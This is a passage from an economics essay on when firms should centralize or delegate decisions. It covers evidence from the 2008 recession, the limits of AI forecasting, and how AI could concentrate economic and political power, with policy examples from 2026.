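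Dessein and colleagues tested their prediction at a large Japanese retailer, using data on 168 department managers in 12 stores around Tokyo. They measured each manager's authority by counting how many of 15 tasks, such as pricing or training, the manager was responsible for. Managers who faced more volatile sales had more tasks if their jobs needed only moderate coordination, and fewer if their jobs needed a lot. The reduction came in five tasks that involve several departments, including marketing and customer service. Across all managers, volatility had no clear relationship with authority. The study covers one company and shows how it assigned authority, but not whether this improved the stores' performance.

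Dessein and colleagues also separate two things that people often mean by turbulence. Local changes can get larger (a higher σ²), which can favor either centralization or delegation. Headquarters can also find it harder to learn about those changes (a lower *s*), which always favors delegation. Dessein and colleagues place the noise in Aghion and colleagues' model in the second category. Someone who argues that turbulence favors local decisions therefore needs to show that it leaves headquarters less informed or that the decisions need little coordination.

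How much headquarters learns also depends on what managers choose to tell it. In the 2008 paper by Alonso and colleagues, division managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other. Headquarters can therefore know more about conditions across the firm than any one manager, even though it observes none of them directly.

### When a crisis calls for central command

A recession, a war or a pandemic hits many places at once, and Weitzman's formula for several producers shows that such shared shocks weaken the argument for local choice. In the city where extra bread quickly loses value, a fixed order to one bakery was better than setting a price by 4. If ten smaller bakeries with the same total costs replace it, and their costs vary independently, setting a price is better by 1.4. Some bakeries cut back while others expand, so the city gets roughly the bread it needs, and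 the bakeries with the lowest costs make more of it. If the same shock hits all ten, they all cut back and the fixed order is again better by 4. In this example, the order is better whenever the correlation between the bakeries' costs is above about 0.26.

A crisis can also raise costs just when people need the product most. A flood might make bread more expensive to bake and also keep families out of their kitchens, so that they need more of it. Bakeries responding to a fixed price would then bake less. Weitzman wrote that in emergencies "it doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices". With one bakery and bread that loses value slowly, the price was better by 1, but if the shocks to marginal cost and marginal benefit had a covariance of 1.5, the order would be better by 0.5.

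Scarce cash creates a similar problem inside a firm. A chain with 100 in the bank might let each of its ten café managers spend up to 15 without approval. In a normal month, four of them might spend the full 15, for a total of 60. If sales collapse everywhere, all ten may want to spend 15 on advertising in the same week, and the chain can't pay the total of 150. Each request may be sensible, but only someone who sees the whole account can tell that the chain can't afford them all. Headquarters could lower the limit to 10 and still let the managers choose the advertisements, but that wouldn't work if one café needed 40 to survive.

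Deep cuts are harder to delegate. Suppose a firm has two half-empty bakeries that each earn 30 before fixed costs of 40, so each loses 10. If the firm closed one and moved its work to the other, the remaining bakery would earn 60 before fixed costs and make a profit of 20. Both managers may know this, but neither is likely to recommend closing their own bakery. The decision needs little local knowledge and gives the managers a serious conflict of interest, so it is a good candidate for headquarters to make.

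These arguments don't show that a crisis calls for centralizing everything. A need for coordination doesn't by itself settle whether to centralize, as Alonso and colleagues' 2008 paper showed. The American politician Jim Ramstad relied on that need after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when he argued that intelligence agencies needed an overall director. In 2009 the Economist Intelligence Unit published advice to centralize and advice to decentralize within months of each other. A firm could follow both, because they were partly about different decisions. The first piece recommended that senior managers scrutinize investments, and the second recommended that the people closest to customers respond to changes in demand.

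DuPont's 1921 solution was also mixed. The head of each product line got full authority over its operations, subject only to the company's Executive Committee. These heads were local only compared with the committee, since each directed a whole line of business.

### Can AI keep up with turbulence?

AI can shorten the delay, *d*, by collecting figures and working out a response within minutes, so most of the four-day delay in the café example could disappear. Only the extra time headquarters needs compared with the manager counts toward *d*. If a truck takes a day to arrive no matter who orders the soup, faster trucks help both of them equally and leave *d* unchanged.

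But headquarters still has to wait until a change appears in its data. Suppose builders who eat at the café tell the manager that their job ends on Friday. Headquarters might need three days of poor sales the next week to see that lunchtime demand has fallen. Even an AI that analyzed the sales instantly would be three days behind the manager. With a daily variance of 3, the loss from delay would be 9, which is more than the coordination gain of 6, so the manager should decide. Headquarters could avoid this delay by asking the manager every day what customers are saying, if the manager is willing to answer.

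AI may also make conditions change faster. If AI cuts headquarters' delay from four days to one, but customers and rivals use AI agents that raise the daily variance from 3 to 12, the loss from delay stays at 12 (4 × 3 before, 1 × 12 after). Headquarters' decisions improve relative to local ones only if its delay falls by a larger factor than the daily variance rises.

Cheaper monitoring does more to help the center. In the bakery example, cutting the cost of monitoring, *m*, from 12 to 2 makes monitoring worthwhile even in the noisy market, where it saves 7.5. Delegation would be better again only if the detection rate fell below about 7 percent, which would require weekly takings to vary by more than 75 either way around an average of 100. AI can also raise the detection rate by comparing bakeries. If a recession lowers takings at every bakery by 30, headquarters can subtract that shared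 fall and look at what remains, but it can't do the same with a shock that hits only one bakery.

AI could also make delegation safer. If headquarters replaced the bakery manager with an AI agent that shared its aims 99 percent of the time, the expected loss from delegating would fall from 30 to 1, less than the cost of even the cheaper monitoring. Headquarters could then let each plant's agent decide alone. This depends on the agents' aims matching its own that closely, and headquarters may need a lot of monitoring to find out whether they do.

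In the department store, the result depends on whose information AI improves. Suppose AI lets other departments hear about a manager's response with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. When the need for coordination is high, the manager's expected loss falls from 0.8σ² to about 0.44σ², below headquarters' 0.5σ². This fits Dessein and Santos' finding that better communication can make organizations more flexible. But if AI also lets headquarters notice a change with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, headquarters' loss falls to 0.2σ², which is again lower than the manager's.

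A headquarters with limited attention has to choose which changes to follow. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) finds that when attention is scarce, the best organization lets only a few tasks adapt, coordinates those closely, and keeps the rest to a plan. AI could increase the number of tasks that a headquarters can adjust.

Weitzman acknowledged that if planners could continually revise their instructions and producers responded at once, it would make no difference whether the planners set prices or quantities. AI brings planners closer to this for costs they can observe, such as the market price of flour. It helps less with costs that only the bakery knows, because a bakery that wants a smaller order can exaggerate them.

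The size of a change therefore matters less than whether the center can see it. Headquarters learns of a sudden jump in the price of milk as soon as the café does, and the jump affects every branch, so it is a poor reason to delegate. A burst water main that closes one street is a much smaller event, but the manager of the café there knows about it first and may be the only person who can tell which customers will still come.

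## Did local discretion help in recessions and in innovation?

Few firms can reorganize during a crisis, so when world trade collapsed in 2008 and 2009, manufacturers had to cope with the division of authority they already had. Some had given their plant managers far more freedom than others. Aghion and colleagues compared how these firms fared in the recession.

### How much freedom did plant managers have?

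Their evidence comes from two surveys. One is the World Management Survey, which interviewed plant managers by telephone in 2006 and provides data on 1,330 firms in ten countries: France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Poland, Portugal, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The interviewers asked the same four questions, on investment, hiring, new products and marketing, that Bloom and colleagues used in their research on factory software. The interviewers knew nothing about the firms' results, and the managers didn't know their answers were being scored. In 72 firms, a different interviewer also called a manager at another plant. The two scores correlated at about 0.5, so the score measures something real about a firm but is far from exact.

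The other survey, by the US Census Bureau, provides data on 8,800 American plants belonging to 3,150 firms (a 2017 draft had about 8,700). It also asked about pay rises and prices. But it asked managers about 2010 and 2005 at the same time, so its measure of autonomy before the crisis depends on memory. A manager whose plant did well might remember having more freedom than headquarters gave. The sample also leaves out plants that closed before 2009.

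Aghion and colleagues measured how hard the crisis hit each industry in each country by comparing the industry's exports from that country in 2008–09 with those in 2006–07. For each American plant, they averaged the changes in US exports of its products, weighting each product by its share of the plant's revenue before the crisis. Suppose a plant earned 70 percent of its revenue from pumps and 30 percent from valves. If US exports of pumps then fell by 20 percent and exports of valves rose by 10 percent, the plant's shock was −14 + 3 = −11 percent. Exports are a useful measure because they depend largely on demand abroad, which a medium-sized firm can hardly influence.

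A second measure was how long an industry's products last. Makers of durable goods tend to suffer most in a recession, because buyers can put off replacing a machine but not buying bread. Managers' decisions in 2008 could not have changed how durable their industry's products were.

### Who shrank less?

The table shows the average yearly change in sales. "More" and "less" autonomy mean above and below the average score in each survey.

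| Survey and industry | More autonomy | Less autonomy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, exports fell | −8.2% | −11.0% | +2.8 |
| Ten countries, exports did not fall | −3.5% | −2.8% | −0.6 |
| US plants, exports fell | −8.0% | −11.1% | +3.1 |
| US plants, exports did not fall | −6.3% | −5.8% | −0.5 |

The text of Aghion and colleagues' revised manuscript gives 11.8 percent for the centralized firms in the first row, which would make the gap 3.6 points. The data printed with the chart give 11.0 percent, so the gap is probably 2.8 points. Either gap is statistically clear. With the smaller gap, a decentralized firm that started with sales of 100 would have sales of about 78 after three years, compared with 72 for a centralized firm. Where exports held up, the small gaps in the other direction could be due to chance.

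Splitting firms into two groups throws away information, so the study also estimates an equation. Let *D* be a plant manager's autonomy, in standard deviations above the average, and *X* the percentage change in exports. Yearly sales growth is then

α*D* + γ*X* + β*DX* + other factors.

A negative β means that autonomy softens the effect of a fall in exports. In the ten-country survey, γ was 0.062 and β was −0.042. If exports fell by 20 percent, annual growth would fall by 1.2 percentage points at a firm with average autonomy, but by only 0.4 points at a firm one standard deviation above the average. With a fuller set of controls, β was −0.047 across the ten countries and about half that, −0.023, among the US plants.

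The first set of estimates also implies that autonomy goes with faster growth when exports grow by less than about 8 percent. Only 12 percent of the firms were below that threshold before the recession, but two thirds were below it during the recession. The exact figure is unreliable, because the estimates with fuller controls put the threshold at about 1 percent for the ten countries and about 25 percent for the United States.

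In hard-hit industries, productivity also held up better in firms with more local autonomy, in both surveys. Profits and stock-market value did too among the American firms, but the ten-country results for these were unclear. People who favor centralizing in a crisis often argue that only headquarters can force through cost cuts, but the study finds no sign that decentralized firms protected their sales while wasting money.

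The advantage appeared in 2008 and lasted about five years, after which the two groups again grew at similar rates. In the hardest-hit American industries, the centralized plants were recovering faster by 2012, so they may have partly caught up.

### Did autonomy cause the difference?

Autonomy was not randomly assigned to these firms. Firms that give their plant managers more autonomy may also have better managers, loyal customers or more cash, and any of these could help in a recession.

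Aghion and colleagues ran the same comparison on growth between 2002 and 2008. If decentralized firms had always done better in the industries that the crisis later hit, the advantage should have appeared in those years, but it didn't. This placebo test can't rule out a hidden strength that matters only in a slump, such as a large reserve of cash. They therefore also controlled for factors such as management quality, workers' education, profit margins, union strength and the use of data in decisions, and the link between autonomy and resilience remained.

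A stricter test compares plants within the same American firm, which share a chief executive and finances. The plants with more autonomy still did better after a fall in exports, and the estimate of β was again −0.023. The remaining worry is that headquarters may give the most freedom to its best plant managers, who might have coped better with the recession even with little autonomy.

Ideally, researchers would find something that changes a firm's autonomy but has no other effect on how it copes with a crisis. In their 2017 draft, Aghion and colleagues tried regional trust, measured as the share of people around a firm's headquarters who agreed that people can generally be trusted. Headquarters in trusting regions delegate more, and the draft reported that the autonomy linked to trust protected firms from the fall in exports.

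But trust can help a firm survive a recession even if headquarters makes every decision. In a trusting region, suppliers may wait longer for payment, and workers may accept shorter hours because they believe the promise of full pay later. The later manuscript moved the trust result to a footnote, which acknowledges this problem. The within-firm comparison is stronger evidence.

### Was turbulence the reason?

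A recession lowers demand, but it can also make demand less predictable. To separate the two, the study measures product churn, the rate at which plants add and drop products. It divides the number of products added and dropped over five years by the average of the plant's starting and ending product counts. A plant that made four products in 2007, then dropped one and added three, would end with six and have a churn of 4/5, or 0.8. The highest possible value is 2, for a plant that replaces all its products.

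Autonomy was associated with faster sales growth in industries where churn rose more between 2007 and 2012. But rising churn did not fully explain the advantage of autonomy in the recession, since controlling for it shrank the effect of the fall in exports by only about a quarter, from −0.040 to −0.031. When the study used durable goods to measure the crisis, the effect shrank by 44 percent. Controlling instead for the volatility of share prices in each industry, another measure of turbulence, reduced the export effect by about a third in the ten-country data.

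Measured turbulence therefore explains part of the advantage, probably less than half. The true share could be larger, since churn and share prices only roughly measure how unpredictable a plant's own market was. Aghion and colleagues also tested the rival idea that fear of bankruptcy had made managers more careful. They found little support for it when they looked at firms' debts and ties to troubled banks, though these tests had far fewer plants. The advantage also remained after they allowed for signs of a greater need to coordinate, such as a firm having many plants or operating in several industries.

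How much autonomy helped also depended on the kind of decision. This table shows how much one standard deviation more autonomy reduced the effect of a 20 percent fall in exports. The figures are calculated from the estimates in Aghion and colleagues' appendix.

| Autonomy over | Ten countries, points of yearly sales growth | US plants, points of yearly sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| New products, sales and marketing | 1.2 | 0.5 |
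| Hiring and investment | 0.0 | 0.3, statistically unclear |

This pattern makes sense if local managers had an advantage because they knew their customers. Most of these manufacturers probably sold to other businesses, and a plant manager who talks to buyers every week may hear of a canceled order long before it appears in the accounts. Knowing the buyers is less useful for deciding how much the firm can afford to invest. So in a recession, headquarters could keep control of large investments and still let plants decide what to sell.

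All these firms were manufacturers, and the ten-country survey sampled only those with 50 to 5,000 workers. A hospital, a bank or a retailer with 5,000 branches might have done better with more central control. The study also covers only one crisis, which began as a financial one.

### From plants to whole countries

In their 2017 draft, Aghion and colleagues suggested that differences in autonomy could account for about 16 percent of the differences in growth between countries after the crisis. A later abstract put the figure at 15 percent, and the published article's abstract does not include the estimate. To calculate it, they applied their equation for firms to whole economies, using each country's average autonomy score and assuming that exports fell by 7.7 percent everywhere.

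French firms, for example, scored 0.66 standard deviations below American ones on autonomy. The equation implies that this should have lowered France's annual growth by 0.45 percentage points relative to the United States. France grew 0.47 points more slowly, so autonomy seems to explain 96 percent of the gap. The same method gives 1 percent for Britain and −113 percent for Sweden, where managers had more autonomy than in the United States but growth was slower.

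The average means little because the percentages differ so much. Dividing the average predicted gap by the average actual gap, instead of averaging the percentages, gives 28 percent. More than half of each predicted gap also comes from α, the effect of autonomy when exports are flat, and the study's estimate of α is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without that part, the 15 percent would fall to about 7 percent. The calculation also applies results from medium-sized manufacturers to shops, farms and governments. It is a rough illustration and doesn't show whether a planned economy would have handled the recession better or worse.

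### Did firms hand over control or take it back?

If local discretion helps in a recession, we might expect firms to give plant managers more of it. Aghion and colleagues found only weak evidence that they do. Hard-hit firms decentralized slightly, but the ten-country result comes from 222 observations and the US result is statistically unclear.

Results from a much larger survey, of more than 14,000 manufacturers in seven European countries, point the other way (Bakonyi and Muraközy, 2019, *Centralization of strategic decisions during the Great Recession*). Firms whose sales fell further were more likely to centralize, and those that centralized tended to make other decisions that favored the short term.

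The two results may differ because the studies measure the shock differently. Sales can fall because local managers made mistakes, which gives headquarters a reason to take over, but a fall in a whole industry's exports is rarely one manager's fault.

Bakonyi and Muraközy also report that firms that centralized grew more slowly after the crisis, even allowing for the size of the shock and the firms' other decisions. This supports the case for local discretion. But executives who centralize may know of trouble that doesn't yet show in the sales figures, such as a large customer about to leave, so their firms might have grown slowly under any structure.

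Evidence from India comes closer to a real experiment, though it doesn't involve a recession. Kala (2024), in *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, studied state-owned firms after the government gave their managers more autonomy over strategic decisions. The managers used this autonomy, and value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs) rose.

Kala found that they also cut back on employee housing and raised markups, the margin of price over cost. Some of the extra value added could therefore have come from customers paying higher prices. If a firm raises its price from 100 to 105 and sells the same amount, its value added rises by 5 per unit even though it produces no more. A finance ministry might welcome the result, but a government that owned the firm partly to house workers or keep prices low might prefer to take the decisions back.

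### The pandemic

The pandemic was a different shock, because governments closed some businesses while demand for others jumped. *Management Practices and Resilience to Shocks* (2024) uses an Italian survey that asked firms how much they expected their sales to grow in 2020. The interviews began before the virus spread and continued as it did, so the study can compare how expectations changed at firms with stronger and weaker management practices. Expected sales growth fell by 8.3 percent on average, but a management score one standard deviation higher raised it by 2.3 percent.

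These are structured practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets, which either headquarters or a plant manager could run. The result therefore doesn't show who should have had the authority, and it is based on expected rather than actual sales. The benefit may also differ between crises. For the 2008 recession, by contrast, Aghion and colleagues found weak evidence that good management helped more in good times than in bad.

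Some problems in a pandemic are clearly better handled centrally. Suppose ten hospitals each want 20 ventilators, but manufacturers can deliver only 100 this month. If the hospitals bid separately, the price rises and the richest hospitals get their machines first, even if their wards are half empty. A central buyer could send the machines to the sickest patients and move them as infections spread. But it would still need honest reports from the hospitals, and each hospital has a reason to exaggerate its need.

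### What small firms can and can't show

A small independent company makes its own decisions locally, so its record in recessions may be relevant. Aghion and colleagues cite Swedish research by Bradley and colleagues (2011) in which independent firms were more likely than subsidiaries to survive downturns. Better local decisions may not fully explain this result. Independent firms have more freedom to decide how to use money and staff, but they also have no parent company that might close them to save another part of the group.

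Share prices are weaker evidence. Shares in small companies sometimes rise faster than those of large ones after a recession, but this may not show that flexibility helped, because they may also have fallen further. Suppose small companies' shares fall from 100 to 50 in the recession and then rise by 60 percent, while large companies' shares fall from 100 to 80 and then rise by 15 percent. The small companies' shares end at 80 and the large companies' at 92.

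Small companies may also recover faster because banks start lending again or because investors become willing to take risks. A study that looks only at companies still listed at the end leaves out those that went bankrupt. A company with 40 employees may have an owner who approves every purchase, so even a fair comparison of small and large companies would measure the effect of size rather than of discretion within them.

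### Forecasts when the past stops being a guide

The headquarters in the 2008 study had no modern AI. Some of the information they missed would now reach them within hours, so the results may overstate the advantage of local managers today. The size of any overstatement depends partly on how well automated forecasts perform when demand suddenly changes.

Many forecasting programs use some version of exponential smoothing, which moves each forecast part of the way toward the latest sales. Suppose a café sells 100 lunches a day until the offices around it close, and then sells 20. If the program corrects a fifth of its error each day, its forecasts are 100 on the first day, 84 on the second and 71 on the third. After *n* days the forecast is

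20 + 80 × 0.8ⁿ.

Over the first ten days, the café would prepare about 357 lunches that nobody buys. With a program that corrected four fifths of its error each day, it would waste only about 100. But that program would also react more to random changes in sales in ordinary times, so no single setting is best for both calm and turbulent periods. If daily sales vary randomly around a steady average, the variance of the faster program's forecast errors is 50 percent higher than that of the slower one.

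A manager who reads the notice on the office door can cut the order on the first day and waste nothing. The retail managers in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* improved on their model in cases like this. Headquarters could now use a language model to read the notice too, if somebody sent a photograph, and to read a government's lockdown announcement for every branch at once. In 2020 the largest changes in demand often followed such public announcements, which headquarters can learn of as quickly as anyone. Local managers would have a greater advantage in a smaller crisis that made no news.

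Sales data can also completely hide a change in demand. Suppose a shop normally stocks 100 packs of toilet paper and sells nearly all of them, then panic buying raises demand to 300. The shop still sells only 100 packs, so a program that uses only daily totals wouldn't order more, but the manager can see the empty shelf. Headquarters could solve this by recording when each product runs out. If the 100 packs sold out in 4 of the day's 12 hours, demand for the full day was probably around 300.

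Better data and AI can therefore remove several of the reasons central forecasts fail, but headquarters may still not have set up the right measurements before it needs them. A fair test would expose local managers and a central AI system to the same sudden change, have both order stock, and compare waste and empty shelves over the following weeks. Accuracy in a normal year would be a poor test, because even the slow program in the café did well until the offices closed.

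### Who decides when the technology is new?

Recessions and new technologies both make old knowledge less useful. In *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2007) assume that a firm can learn how an investment will turn out by watching other firms that have already made it. The more headquarters can learn this way, the less it needs its own manager's judgment.

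Suppose a bakery chain is deciding whether one of its plants should buy a new kind of oven. The plant manager knows whether the oven would be profitable but has personal reasons for wanting it or not, and so makes the profitable choice only 70 percent of the time. If many similar bakeries have tried the oven, headquarters can copy the successful ones and be right 90 percent of the time, so it should decide. If bakeries differ so much that copying others would be right only 60 percent of the time, the manager should decide. The manager should also decide if nobody has tried the oven, because headquarters could only guess.

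The theory therefore predicts more local authority in firms close to the technological frontier, which have few others to learn from, and in industries where firms differ a lot. Aghion and colleagues report finding this pattern in data on French and British firms. Because they compared different firms at one time, their evidence shows that firms near the frontier delegate more, but not that delegating made them more innovative.

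AI would probably strengthen the case for central decisions about technologies that others already use. If it could identify which bakeries are comparable, it might raise headquarters' success rate in the varied industry from 60 to 75 percent, and headquarters would then make the decision. It would help less with an oven that nobody has tried, unless it could simulate the baking well enough to replace a trial. Wide use of AI might therefore centralize decisions about copying while leaving many first experiments to people on site.

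Later American data partly support this. Aghion and colleagues found that plant managers had about 0.2 standard deviations more autonomy in the fifth of industries with the highest product churn than in the fifth with the lowest. The link was stronger for decisions about products and marketing than for hiring, pay and investment. Rising churn also made autonomy more valuable in younger markets and in industries whose products differ more from one firm to another.

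In firms that delegated more, plants differed more from each other in how many products they added. We'd expect this if managers used their freedom to try different things, and it gives a firm more experiments to learn from. It can also mean that several plants make the same mistake before anyone compares results.

In a survey of the research, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) reported that volatile sales don't seem to discourage franchising. Economists had expected fewer franchises and more company-owned outlets where sales are volatile, because a franchise owner bears the risk of a bad year. According to Aghion and colleagues, Lafontaine and Slade suggested that local knowledge is worth more in such places and makes up for the risk.

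None of this evidence measures invention directly. A product that is new to a plant may have been sold elsewhere for decades, so product churn better measures how quickly a plant adapts than how much it invents.

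## What could keep decisions dispersed, and at what cost?

Turbulence gives firms reasons to delegate, but other people may want dispersed decisions even where central control is more profitable. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, an arrangement is efficient if it maximizes the joint surplus of headquarters and its managers, regardless of anyone else's losses. If a merged chain gains influence over lawmakers, for example, the voters who lose by it have no part in the deal. The chain and its managers may therefore agree to centralize even when doing so leaves the country worse off.

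### How does economic control become political power?

One route that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe is lobbying. Suppose a change in food law would be worth 10 million a year to grocers, and a campaign for it costs 500,000. A chain with 60 percent of the market would gain 6 million a year and could pay for the campaign by itself. If the market were instead split equally among 1,000 grocers, each would gain only 10,000 and would be tempted to let the others pay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research suggesting that US policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens.

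Small producers do sometimes organize. In the 1870s the Grange, an association of American farmers, helped win state laws that limited what railroads and grain elevators could charge. Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026), in *AI Needs a Grange*, propose the movement as a model for giving local communities a say over AI. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, warns that the power of the largest AI companies could bring back the corrupt politics of that era, the Gilded Age.

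The other route is control of information. Companies whose AI searches, summarizes and selects the news can influence what voters see. In July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search ranked its parent company's own services, such as flight and shopping comparison, more favorably than competing ones. The penalty was 460 million euros, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* (2026). The case shows that a company that runs a search engine can rank results for its own benefit, but not that any company has done so to win a vote.

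AI may also help citizens. In a hopeful scenario from Page (2026), *AI and democracy*, voters use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and what those politicians said before. But governments can also use AI to monitor voters. Total surveillance once required armies of informants, and Etzioni points out in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* that AI removes most of that cost. Etzioni also asks whether power over AI or access to it is growing faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralization than on whether those in charge have to answer to anyone.

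### Will people still learn to decide?

Centralization can also weaken the reasons to acquire skills. Suppose a course on local food costs a café manager 3,000 and would add 10,000 to the café's profit, of which the manager keeps half. The course is worth taking if the manager chooses the menu, but not if headquarters does, because the manager would then earn nothing from the skill. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry about the political consequences, because education and civic skills tend to go with stable democracy.

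In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs over the internet during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be present to look after something local. In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscles, but electric communication made human brains more useful, and large organizations needed many more people to process information. Myerson suggests that the literate middle class they formed may have helped democracy spread. Because AI does the networkers' own work, it could push people back toward caretaking jobs and leave fewer people directing larger organizations.

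In this account, people still do local work, but much of the authority to make decisions moves elsewhere. For example, a caretaker may still repair the café's oven after an AI at headquarters has decided which oven to buy.

Myerson fears that concentrated global power could undermine political institutions unless societies reinforce their "local foundations". His earlier work on federalism helps explain why. Politicians can prove themselves in elected local governments, which gives voters tested alternatives to the national leaders, but only if those governments control something important.

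Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidize education. A firm may prefer training an AI to training an employee, because the employee can use the new skill to demand higher pay. The tax would make training an AI less attractive, but it would also discourage harmless uses of AI. A government could pay for schools from other taxes, and subsidies alone wouldn't give graduates any decisions to make.

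### What can the law change?

#### Who may own

Merger control lets a regulator or court stop one company from buying another. In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A chain that buys one café in each of 100 towns may never break that rule, because no town loses a competitor. The law also doesn't regulate how much freedom the chain gives its managers.

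Structural separation goes further and bans one company from owning two kinds of business. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports on a December 2026 proposal by US Representative Pramila Jayapal. It is modeled on the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. A company that rents out computing power and also sells AI has a reason to give its own models the best terms. If it had no models, it would gain most by serving the highest-paying developer.

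The proposed split has not been tried yet. It could raise costs, because separate companies would find it harder to design chips, data centers and models together. Jayapal's framework would also require federal charters and safety testing, which would give the government more say over who may build AI.

Safety is also an argument for loosening competition law. Gold (2026) reports that senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill, an effort that gained new significance as the safety debate grew. An exemption could let rival developers agree on tests or a slower pace of development, but it might also make it easier for them to make agreements that benefit only themselves.

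#### Who can use the knowledge

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized search data with rival search engines. Google's first offer shows how a company can comply with such a rule without helping competitors much. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed that exact query in the previous 13 months, and the data were on average 4.5 months old, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. The offer removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and attracted no meaningful uptake, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026).

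The missing queries were the ones closest to Hayek's knowledge of time and place. Millions of people search for the weather, but perhaps a dozen search for a bakery that opens on a holiday in one small town. A rival can easily guess what the millions want, but it needs recent data to learn what the dozen want.

In July 2026 the Commission therefore required Google to wait at least seven days after a search before sharing the data, and to place each user in a group of at least 1,000 similar users. Google may charge roughly what the sharing costs. AI chatbots that offer search can apply for the data, but they may not use it to train general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes a second decision, which gives rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as Google's own assistant, so a user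 could ask any assistant to book a taxi.

Data sharing starts in January 2027, so its effect is still unknown. Earlier measures under the same law had modest results. They moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser but left Google with about 90 percent of searches, according to an analysis cited in PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* (2026). Microsoft's Bing may be the first to gain from the new data, since it already has the infrastructure to use them.

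An applicant also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years in the business or more than 50 million euros of investment. The measure may spread knowledge from one very large company to several smaller ones, but small local businesses such as cafés will not qualify. Google objects that it would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies. The Commission's audits and limits on use reduce that risk, but they required a decision more than 300 pages long.

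#### Who has the AI

Open-weight models let people run an AI that no supplier can withdraw. In The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, the researcher Saffron Huang discusses "pre-distribution", which means giving people access to the technology at the start instead of compensating them afterwards. The EU's AI Act does a little of this by exempting developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. It is hard to tell whether the exemption has led to more open models, since companies also release them for commercial reasons.

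A US Senate draft would work in the other direction for the most dangerous models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The government would have to block an open-weight model before its release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

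#### Who may choose

Some rules reserve a decision for a person. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention licensed pilots and physicians, and the wish for a human judge at sentencing. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, generally gives people the right not to face a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied Article 22 to a credit-scoring agency because lenders relied heavily on its scores. A bank can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

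But the employee needs enough time to review each application, not just approve it. If a bank receives 600 applications a day and one person reviews them all in eight hours, each gets 48 seconds. At 12 minutes per application, the bank would need 15 reviewers. All 15 could work at headquarters, since a rule that a human must decide doesn't require the human to be local. To protect local discretion, the law would have to specify where the reviewer works or what the reviewer must know.

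Such rules also have to bind competitors. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that firms that want to keep some discretion may have to give it up when rivals automate fully. They expect slow human decisions to severely limit growth, so they doubt that people would keep them for long. The argument is theoretical and applies best where faster competitors win. It applies less to courts, which don't compete for customers on speed.

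### What does dispersal cost?

Suppose central control would raise a country's yearly output from 100 to 103, but would also add one percentage point to the yearly chance that a few companies capture the government. If capture would cost 400 in total, the expected loss is 4 a year, which is more than the gain of 3, so keeping decisions dispersed is better. If the added chance were only half a point, the expected loss would be 2 and central control would be better. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and much of the disagreement is about how large it is.

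The 3 units of lost output could come from several places. Separate owners may fail to coordinate, like an airline captain who waits for late passengers and makes others miss their connections. Ten companies may each pay to build the same forecasting system. Useful information may also stay divided among organizations. If ten hospitals each see two patients with the same rare reaction to a drug, each may blame chance, while anyone who saw all 20 cases would suspect the drug. Hospitals can share such reports without sharing an owner, but somebody has to set up the system and make them use it.

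Goldfarb expects AI to strengthen local actors but warns that this isn't necessarily good. The internet let more people publish, but it also produced echo chambers, which personalized AI could make worse. Wider access to AI could also make it easier to carry out cyberattacks, run misinformation campaigns and obtain advanced weapons.

This last danger depends heavily on the number of people who hold a dangerous model. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 holders, the chance that somebody misuses it is about 1 percent. With a million holders, misuse is almost certain. Independent funders were valuable because only one of them had to recognize a good idea, but the same logic makes many independent holders dangerous, since one holder's misuse is enough to cause harm. Wide access helps defenders too, but developing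 a defense against a new pathogen may take much longer than developing the pathogen.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) accepts that a very powerful AI can't be open to everyone, anonymous for everyone and safe for everyone at once. But it argues against centralizing AI to compete with China, because an authoritarian state will always be better at centralization. One compromise is to restrict the few capabilities that could kill many people and leave the rest open. A café can forecast its stock, for example, without a model that can design viruses. This compromise works only if developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the rest, and a general model's skill in biology may be hard to remove.

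Keeping decisions dispersed may require some central authority. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw summarizes Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralization succeeds only within a framework that coordinates local actors, sets boundaries and steps in when things go wrong.

### Can a firm keep discretion in reserve?

A firm might avoid some of these costs by centralizing in calm periods and delegating in a crisis. A hypothetical chain earns 2 more per calm month under central control, but 10 more per crisis month if skilled local managers decide. Over ten years, it has 108 calm months and then a 12-month crisis. The table compares its options against keeping central control for all ten years.

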